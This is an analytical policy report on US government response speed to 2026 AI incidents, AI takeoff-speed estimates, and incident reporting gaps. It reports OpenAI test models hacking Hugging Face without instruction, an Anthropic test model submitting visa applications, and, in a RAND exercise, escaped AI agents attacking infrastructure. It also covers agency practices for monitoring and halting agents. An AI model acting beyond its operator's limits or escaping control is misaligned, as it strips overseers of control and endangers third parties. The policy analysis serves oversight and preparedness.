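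The accord had no detailed timetable until officials met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

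If the companies meet these dates, they will have auditors 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure. A mandatory rule would probably take much longer, since the median federal rule takes 401 days from first notice to final version. This speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach, and a fairly strong one if companies want to cooperate. The argument is weaker when an auditor recommends something expensive, as might happen if a company were advised to stop a training run while its main competitor kept going. Nothing in the accord would prevent the company from ignoring the advice or leaving the agreement.

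### The task forces and the guidelines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, its chairman, leads it with three other officials. The force will consult groups including AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 120 days started when the force adopted its charter at that meeting, so they end on 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of AI models. They did not discuss any new laws or rules.

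That week the force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to fix problems. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary and a vice chair of the force, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents, which could help it detect them much sooner. But no new rule backed the leaders' warning, so it's unclear what the force would do to a company that reported late.

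The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review calls them the first government effort to explain how to reduce the risks of such agents. The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The definition covers problems caused by the AI system itself, while ordinary computer security treats the system as a possible target of attack.

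Under the practices, companies should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security, and should build ways to stop an agent quickly. They should keep agents away from the software that monitors them. After an incident, they should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, and keep the model weights and records that investigators will need. Before restarting, they should replay the incident to check that the new safeguards would have caught it. A company that did all this would be much less likely to repeat what happened in July.

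The agencies made all ten practices voluntary, except for reporting duties that other laws already impose. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which could affect contracts, insurance and lawsuits. That would put pressure on developers, but slowly, because insurers have to rewrite their questionnaires and courts usually rule after someone has been harmed.

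The Justice Department announced its task force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, its purpose is to protect American AI from foreign governments, international criminals and fraudsters. None of these threats caused the Hugging Face breach, in which the models acted without instructions from an attacker. The task force may therefore be useful without making a similar breach less likely.

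### Why was one response so much faster?

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official response | Same day | 3 days | 2 days |
| Main measure | Executive order, after 56 days | Export-control letter, after 3 days | Accord, after 70 days |
| Who decided | The president | The Commerce Department | The president and six companies |
| Power used | Authority over federal agencies | Export-control law | None |
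| Did companies comply? | They could choose to take part | Yes, under protest | Six signed, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| Binding limits on developers | None | Access blocked for 18 days | None |

Response times differed because of delays after officials learned of the events, when the White House had to decide what it wanted and then get companies to agree to it. Officials reacted to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, faster than they did to Fable 5, but still took 56 days to produce an order. By 23 July at the latest, they knew what OpenAI's models had done.

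The available legal power explains more about how fast Washington reacted. The June letter used export controls, a power officials already had, just as the Federal Reserve used an existing power to lend to AIG in 2008. But export controls would have suited the July breach much less well, because the problem was that OpenAI had lost control of models in its own test, not that foreigners were using them.

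But the government had other options in July. The Defense Production Act was still in force, and officials could have tried to use its inspection power to examine OpenAI's testing systems within weeks. Instead, the White House said it was monitoring the situation. The president's reluctance to restrict companies probably explains some of the wait, since the lack of a suitable power can't explain all of it.

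Speed also depended on the type of measure. Commerce only had to tell one company to stop doing something, which is easy to describe and check. After the breach, the government wanted several companies to change how they trained and tested their models, and there was no agreed standard for doing that safely. The accord was finished sooner because it left most of the details, which were the hard part, for later.

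Anthropic may also have been an unusually easy target because the administration was already in a dispute with it. Officials might have hesitated longer before taking away a popular product from a company they liked. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, which is some evidence against this. But OpenAI was free to refuse, so the request was much milder than the order to Anthropic, which took effect immediately.

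Three cases from a single year can't separate these explanations. In the fastest response, officials used an existing power to give a simple order to a single company they distrusted, and any of these factors could explain the speed. A similar letter to a friendlier company would help show whether distrust mattered.

### Did the agencies work together?

The Fable 5 letter shows that one department can act quickly, but it is poor evidence that departments can act on a shared plan, because in some ways it worked against the June order. In that order, Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced AI tools for defending their networks, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, Commerce's letter led Anthropic to switch off two of its most advanced models for everyone, including network defenders.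 Commerce then took more than a week to let a few cybersecurity firms use them again.

Commerce also had only a consulting role in the new testing process, yet it restricted the first models. It may well have consulted the NSA and the White House before sending the letter, and the order did not take away its export powers. But companies that had just read about a voluntary process could not have expected a ban from another department. The Brennan Center called the ban chaotic and blamed the administration's cuts to agencies, its contradictory aims on AI regulation and its openness to outside influence.

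The response to the Hugging Face breach was slower but in some respects better coordinated. NIST, the NSA and CISA agreed on one set of practices and one definition of an AI control incident, which makes their reports easier to compare. The Super Intelligence Force also divided up the work, with Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, handling the accord and Michael handling incident reporting.

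Reporting was still split among several offices. Under the October practices, a company should make any legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily tell Commerce's testing centre and a security centre at the NSA what its agents did. Michael is building another channel for the force. A company might therefore have to contact five offices while still trying to shut down an escaped agent. The force could fix this before February by making one office responsible for taking the first call and telling the others.

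## How much time would a fast takeoff leave?

In 2026 the US government's fastest response to an AI event took three days. The executive order took 56 days, and the testing framework was due after 116. None of these delays would matter much in a takeoff lasting five years, but a three-month takeoff would be over before the framework was ready. Most published estimates fall between those two lengths. They differ mainly in the assumed effect of better AI on the pace of AI research.

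### Why progress could speed up

AI that can do research has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assess the resulting feedback loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate their own research.

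One estimate of how large the automated workforce could be starts with OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person up to eight hours. This implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers employ, though the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may be wrong.

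*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the software loop alongside others in which AI improves chip designs and chip factories. These hardware loops are slower because building a chip factory takes years, whereas a company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately. A takeoff lasting months would therefore have to come mainly from software.

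### What could hold it back

Research usually gets harder as people find the easy improvements, so a growing workforce may only keep progress at the same speed. Economists measure this with a number called r, roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would mean acceleration. But in two of the areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1. The estimates also come from years in which companies were buying far more chips, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the chips.

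Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. Millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. But small experiments can sometimes predict what will work at large scale, and nobody knows how far researchers can rely on them.

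As AI sped up other work, the tasks it can't do would increasingly limit the pace of research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can make research at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress for this reason. Making AI cheaper to run supplies more automated labour for the same tasks, which eventually stops helping because people still have to do the rest. Making AI more capable reduces the number of tasks left to people.

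AI may also help with only some parts of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at half its maximum speed, so AI can at most double its speed. They expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows as the remaining parts become the bottleneck. An official watching from outside might not be able to tell a spurt from the start of a takeoff.

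Finally, some work takes time. The longest training runs last three months or more. A company could get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but it's unclear how much that would help. The length of training runs is a fairly strong reason to doubt that takeoff could last only two weeks, since AI would have to go from helping with research to far exceeding human experts without a new full-length training run.

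### How long would it take?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the best-known argument for a slow takeoff in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build very powerful AI, which would already have large effects on the economy. For example, AI that makes the economy grow by 50 percent a year would arrive before AI that makes it grow by 100 percent, probably years before. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which any government would notice.

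Christiano argued for a slow takeoff but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks economic growth could stay at around 5 percent a year until a powerful AI kills everyone.

Even a takeoff that is slow in technical terms could give little economic warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but remains too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before the takeoff ends. Officials who waited for unusual growth figures would lose most of the available time, even though engineers at AI companies saw the change coming.

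In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, modeled how much of the economy AI could automate as computing power and algorithms improve. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected AI clearly better than humans to follow within another year. He considered it misleading to call this "slow", because change can be gradual and still happen very fast.

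In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden looked only at the period after AI has fully automated AI research. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time. They measured progress at the pace of recent years, so three years of it is about the distance from the first version of ChatGPT to the models of late 2025.

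*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and far better than people at all intellectual work nine months later, in December. It assumes that automated coding speeds up research enough to produce automated researchers, which speed it up further. Kokotajlo and colleagues later moved the start back by a few years, then revised their forecasts again in April 2026. A later start would give the government longer to prepare, but it wouldn't by itself make takeoff longer.

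Chan and colleagues work out a newer estimate from the average of the three values of r, which is about 1.4. At present, improvements in software double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would therefore take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and it assumes that r stays constant.

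Most of the speed-up would come near the end. By the same formula, progress would be only a little over twice as fast as today after ten and a half months, and five times as fast by month 15. Its speed would then double in about two months. If the government wasn't alarmed until progress reached five times today's speed, nearly 90 percent of the 17 months would already have passed.

| Estimate | Starts when | Ends when | Duration |
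|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2018) | AI greatly speeds up economic growth | Output doubles within a year | Years |
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do 20% of jobs | AI is clearly better than humans | Up to about 4 years |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI fully automates AI research | More than three years' progress is complete | Probably under a year |
| *AI 2027* | AI is better than the best programmers | AI far exceeds humans at all intellectual work | 9 months |
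| Chan and colleagues | AI fully automates AI research | Progress is ten times as fast | About 17 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from where each estimate starts. Davidson's four years begin when AI can do a fifth of jobs, whereas the two newer models leave out the period when AI gradually takes over research. Adding even one year for that period would turn the 17 months into 29. None of these estimates is as short as two weeks, although Wasil and colleagues' emergency scenario allows for a final jump of only days.

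### Has it already started?

If takeoff starts as soon as AI noticeably speeds up AI research, it may have started already. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic chose both measures and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second, so outsiders can't easily check them.

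Research also involves choosing what to try next, which matters at least as much as writing code. Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at the company can complete in hours or days.

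Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now keep speeding up if companies stopped adding people and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which a software-driven explosion would require. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score.

On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency will come as quickly as the last only if those 4.5 points roughly double effective research. That requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

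The best available evidence suggests a productivity gain of less than 15 percent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

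The true figure may be below 9 percent, because the engineers were probably exaggerating, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and engineering is only one part of research. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

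The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that r, which is poorly measured, is 1. The estimates behind the 17-month calculation average 1.4. Putting 1.4 into Cunningham and colleagues' formula lowers the threshold to about 11 percent, which removes most of the gap between it and 9 percent. The comparison is rough because the two groups define research effort somewhat differently.

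The index doesn't yet show a takeoff. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, put its growth over the previous two years at about 14 points a year. The best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, a similar rate. So far, AI has changed how the companies work much more than how fast they progress.

Steady progress is only moderately reassuring, however. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. Progress in the model can also be fast without any self-amplification. In a version with several companies, shared improvements can make the whole industry self-amplifying even though no single company is, so an inspector who looked at only one company's research could miss it.

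Forecasters also disagree. In a survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined) would triple its pace by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the survey's, since an AI might build its successor without doing it much faster than people would.

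### What does a delay cost?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons first doubled about every seven months, and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Other recent estimates of the doubling time are longer. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) puts it at roughly four months.

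If time horizons double every d days, then a delay of t days multiplies them by:

2^(t/d)

The table applies this to the executive order's 56 days, the testing framework's 116 days, and a three-year effort to pass a law and carry it out. The middle column uses the four-month figure.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months (213 days) | Doubling every 4 months (122 days) | Doubling every 3 months (89 days) |
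|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 116 days | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Three years | 35 times | 500 times | 5,000 times |

Suppose officials start work on a measure when the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the best model would reach 22 hours by the time the order was signed and 31 hours by the time the framework was due. After three years it would reach about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. Officials would be dealing with a somewhat better version of the AI they were worried about after the shorter delays, but a very different kind of AI after three years.

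The uncertainty about the doubling time barely affects the results for short delays, but it changes the three-year result more than a hundredfold. The three-year figures also extend the trend far beyond what METR can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which Mythos Preview had already reached. Officials therefore can't use this measure to check whether the best models are still on the trend.

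The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but in a takeoff the doubling time would shorten. If it fell to 30 days, time horizons would multiply by about 15 during the 116-day delay, instead of 1.9. If shortages of chips or data slowed progress, time horizons would grow less during the delay than the table shows.

A model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clearly checkable answers, and a model can improve quickly at those without getting better at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A 50 percent success rate may also be far too low for an attack that has to work the first time, but enough for a hacker who can try a thousand times.

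Some dangers appear at a threshold. Going from 22 to 31 hours might not affect anyone's safety, or it might let a model carry out a whole cyberattack alone. The danger also depends on who can use the model and how well others can defend themselves. In computer security, AI can speed up defence as well as attack. In biology, Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, but someone has to make, deliver and inject every dose of a vaccine.

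### Which measures would be ready in time?

The next table shows how much time would remain once a measure was working, for four delays and four lengths of takeoff. The figures are based on the assumption that officials get a credible warning on the first day of takeoff and that a measure is still useful until the last day.

| Delay | Example | Five-year takeoff | One-year takeoff | Three-month takeoff | Two-week takeoff |
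|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | Blocking one company's release under an existing law | Nearly 5 years | Nearly 12 months | 87 days | 11 days |
| Two months | Signing an executive order, or sending in emergency inspectors | 4 years 10 months | 10 months | 1 month | Too late |
| Four months | Designing a voluntary testing scheme | 4 years 8 months | 8 months | Too late | Too late |
| Three years | Passing a law, writing the rules and hiring the staff | 2 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |

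In a five-year takeoff, even an ordinary law would arrive with two years left. A one-year takeoff would be too short to pass new laws at anything like the usual speed, but long enough for everything the government did in 2026. In a three-month takeoff, officials would have to rely on powers they already had.

Both assumptions behind the table are optimistic. If officials learned of a three-month takeoff a month after it began, a measure that takes two months wouldn't start working until the last day. Some measures also have to work well before the end. If a model escaped halfway through a three-month takeoff, officials would have only 45 days to halt its training before it escaped, and the emergency inspectors would take at least that long to arrive.

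Because progress would keep speeding up, acting early would prevent far more of it than acting late. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, three of the nine doublings would happen in the first ten and a half months. A halt at that point would prevent the other six, while a halt in month 15 would prevent three. But in the eleventh month, an official arguing for a halt could point only to progress a little over twice as fast as usual, which might easily be a temporary spurt.

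Only the three-day response in the table was fast enough for a two-week takeoff, and it overstates what the government can do. That response, the 2026 export-control letter, only kept customers from using two finished models. Officials haven't yet done anything within two weeks that would stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

### Acting before takeoff begins

The government's speed would matter even in a two-week takeoff, because officials can do most of the slow work before it starts. A three-year programme begun four years before takeoff would be ready a year early. Only the steps that depend on knowing that takeoff has begun would have to fit into the two weeks.

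In the invented case of an AI company whose model sped up research tenfold, a halt took 65 days. It would come sooner if Congress had already passed a law requiring companies to report such results and letting officials order a halt. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If the same deadline applied to sudden jumps in research speed, detection would take three days. A decision under a plan agreed in advance might take two more, and a shutdown the company had already practised might take one. The halt would come on day 6, with eight days left.

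Even in this prepared case, the reporting deadline takes up more than a fifth of the takeoff. A deadline that is short by ordinary standards can therefore be too long, and officials would have to set deadlines with the shortest plausible takeoff in mind.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Some of this preparation takes a long time. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Installing it widely would require a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, whom the government could not hire and train during a takeoff of two weeks or even three months.

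A software-driven takeoff also needs a large existing stock of chips. Companies take years to build data centres, which are big, hot and hard to hide, so even a very sudden takeoff would follow years of visible construction. Officials could use that time to find out where the computers are, who runs them and how to switch them off, without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve.

Preparation helps less when officials prepare for the wrong scenario, because a two-week takeoff would probably leave no time to replace a measure that failed. For example, a plan to halt one company would do little if three companies reached the same point together, or if the model had already copied itself to computers that nobody had listed.

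The government may also run out of time to prepare. According to one tentative extrapolation in Chan and colleagues' paper, AI will be able by mid-2028 to complete research projects that take people months. A three-year programme begun in January 2027 would finish in January 2030, about a year and a half later.

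## Would officials recognise the danger and agree on a response?

Even a government that had prepared for years would have to learn that takeoff had begun. The first evidence would probably appear inside an AI company, in test results or in how quickly its researchers were finishing their work. Someone there would have to decide to tell officials, who would then have to believe it and agree on a response.

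### What officials can see from outside

| Sign of danger | Who notices first | How the government would find out |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a much larger data centre | Anyone nearby | By looking |
| A model already on sale proves dangerous | Users and outside testers | By testing the model or reading about it |
| A model breaks into another organisation's computers | The victim or the developer | From a report by either |
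| An unreleased model does alarmingly well in tests | The developer | Through voluntary testing, or from the developer |
| AI speeds up a company's own research | The developer | From the developer |

A speed-up in a company's own research is the clearest sign of a takeoff, but officials would find it hard to notice. The model doing the research may have no customers and may not yet have harmed anyone outside the company, so there may be no complaints to alert them. Officials could count the company's chips without learning what it was using them for.

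The federal testing centre's agreements with developers only partly fill this gap, because they focus on testing models before release. A company could use a model for its own research for months without planning to release it. Officials could demand information under the Defense Production Act, but they would first need a reason to ask. Nothing has replaced the reporting duty that ended when Biden's order was revoked.

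*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three tabletop exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France talked through an invented crisis. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks. The players had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Their government had also publicly funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake.

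The US government is better placed than these players were because it has a testing centre. But President Trump has tied the success of American AI companies to the race with China, so his officials might also be reluctant to believe bad news about one of those companies.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Even insiders find it hard to measure how much AI is speeding up their research, and engineers tend to overestimate how much it helps them. Even an honest company could therefore warn the government too late, or raise a false alarm.

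### How late do companies report?

OpenAI's models began hacking Hugging Face on 9 July 2026, and the company disclosed their role 12 days later. Officials may have heard privately before then. A 12-day delay would use up 13 percent of a three-month takeoff and 86 percent of a two-week one. The breach was also easier to discover than a speed-up in research would be, because an outside organisation could find traces of it in its own systems.

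Some delay is reasonable. A company needs time to work out what its agents did, and if it reports too soon, it might tell officials that the danger is over when it isn't. But it could tell them on the first day that something has gone wrong and send the details later.

Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. More than four years later, on 1 October 2026, the rule implementing it was still under White House review, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027. The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, so a company that is slow to notice an incident can report it later.

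The rule is a poor fit for AI developers. It applies to companies that experience an incident, so Hugging Face might have had to report the July breach, but it's less clear that OpenAI would have. A sudden speed-up in AI research would probably not count as an incident, since it wouldn't by itself put anyone's computer systems at risk.

### The law that protects companies when they share

Companies also worry that someone will use what they tell the government against them in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also called CISA but separate from the agency, removes some of this risk. It gives companies legal protection when they share ways to defend against attacks or "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attack came from. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the Act also exempts such sharing from antitrust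 law and keeps business information confidential.

Sharing under the Act is voluntary, but it has grown. Homeland Security passed 300,000 unclassified indicators and defensive measures to private organisations in 2017 and 12 million in 2020, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025).

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and since the ten years ended it has relied on short extensions:

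| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires, and a government shutdown begins the next day |
| Late 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 as part of the deal to end the shutdown |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | Trump signs an extension to 30 September, backdated to cover the gap |
| September 2026 | Congress extends it to 11 December |

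*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported on 23 November that the law was due to expire again in 18 days.

The Act has broad support in both parties. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it and insists on adding a provision about free speech. The House instead put an extension to 2035 into the annual defence bill. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of debating its own version of the bill, but that wasn't enough to overcome Democratic opposition. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the Democrats' leader objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding. So although the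 Act is popular and addresses a familiar danger, it has gone more than a year without a lasting renewal, largely because of disputes about other issues.

Another lapse could affect Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, which Trump's June order created. Industry groups told House leaders that the administration considers the programme "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). These groups want the legal protection for their members, so they have reason to stress the danger. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared.

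Even permanently renewing the Act would help with only part of the detection problem. If an escaped model were attacking other people's computers, the victims could share what they saw without much fear of lawsuits, and officials might spot the pattern sooner. But the Act protects information about attacks and defences, so a company that told officials its unreleased model had sped up AI research would probably have to rely on other protections.

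### Would more time lead to better decisions?

Many people expect a slow AI takeoff to be safer than a fast one because governments could learn from problems with weaker AI, act on early warnings and agree that the danger is serious. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that governments had the same advantages in the pandemic and that most wasted them.

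Governments had dealt with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but what they learned didn't transfer well to Covid-19, partly because people without symptoms could spread it. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic spread in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. To respond in time, officials had to act before most people agreed there was a problem, and risk looking as if they had panicked.

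Krakovna expected much the same with AI. Safeguards that worked on weaker systems might fail on more general ones, and people could keep dismissing each new advance as not real AI. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Commenters on her post disagreed about whether the comparison was fair. One thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would spread through the economy for years and be as obvious as cars. In early 2020 it took careful analysis to see that the virus was worse than flu. Another replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given the world plenty of warning.

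Krakovna accepted part of the objection. She thought the response during 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 was most relevant to one lasting years. But she doubted that highly visible AI would end disagreement about the danger. If every home had a robot, she argued, some people would point out that theirs wasn't trying to take over the world and conclude that the fears were overblown.

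Another commenter argued that the pandemic brought many new problems at once, such as broken supply chains and long stay-at-home orders. The basic reasons why AI systems pursue the wrong goals, the commenter said, would probably stay much the same as the systems get more powerful, so officials and researchers could study them in advance. Krakovna replied that governments could easily have predicted the shortage of protective equipment. The commenter conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already understood, which considerably weakens the commenter's objection.

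The same commenter made a stronger point about timing. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but a two-month delay in a five-year AI takeoff would leave nearly all of that time to respond. The commenter added that AI might never produce a clear moment of crisis that made everyone hurry.

Some readers were more pessimistic than Krakovna. One expected AI to become a partisan issue and dangerous systems to find human allies who would help block a response.

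Krakovna later added examples from the rest of the pandemic. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to "cancel Christmas", though officials knew that early lockdowns worked better. Britain and Canada banned some travel after Omicron was already spreading at home. People also took a long time to agree that masks mattered. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that practice helps, at least with warnings that resemble earlier ones.

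*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post that also looks back on the whole pandemic, argues that governments usually respond neither as well nor as badly as they could, so plans that require unusual competence deserve little weight. One reader objected that a middling response is no comfort if it also ends in disaster.

Krakovna makes a good case that governments waste warnings. They failed to take cheap, familiar precautions, and the CDC's faulty test kits show that they could also fail after taking the threat seriously. Her conclusion about slow takeoff is harder to defend, because a government that needs two months to react would get several attempts if takeoff lasted five years, but at most one if it lasted three months.

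The events of 2026 fit her later comment about practice. Officials warned the banks about Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, probably because they already understood what a hacker could do to a bank. They have no comparable experience of AI that automates research. A series of hacking incidents might therefore help officials respond faster to the next one without helping them recognise a takeoff.

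After the Hugging Face breach, officials also knew what had happened long before they settled on a response. Krakovna's argument requires officials to agree on a response as well as recognise the problem, and recognising it may be easier.

### Rehearsing the crisis

The think tank RAND has been running "Day After AGI" exercises, in which people practise making such decisions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a looser term for advanced AI. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

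A run lasts two hours, and the 10 to 16 players don't have to prepare. In many runs they play the president's most senior security advisors, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

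The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

In the first half, players' recommendations depended mainly on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could have made the crisis much worse.

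Players found some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. All four groups also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which systems those were, or whether the government could shut them down without switching off everything else. They started from Homeland Security's list of critical sectors because they had nothing more precise.

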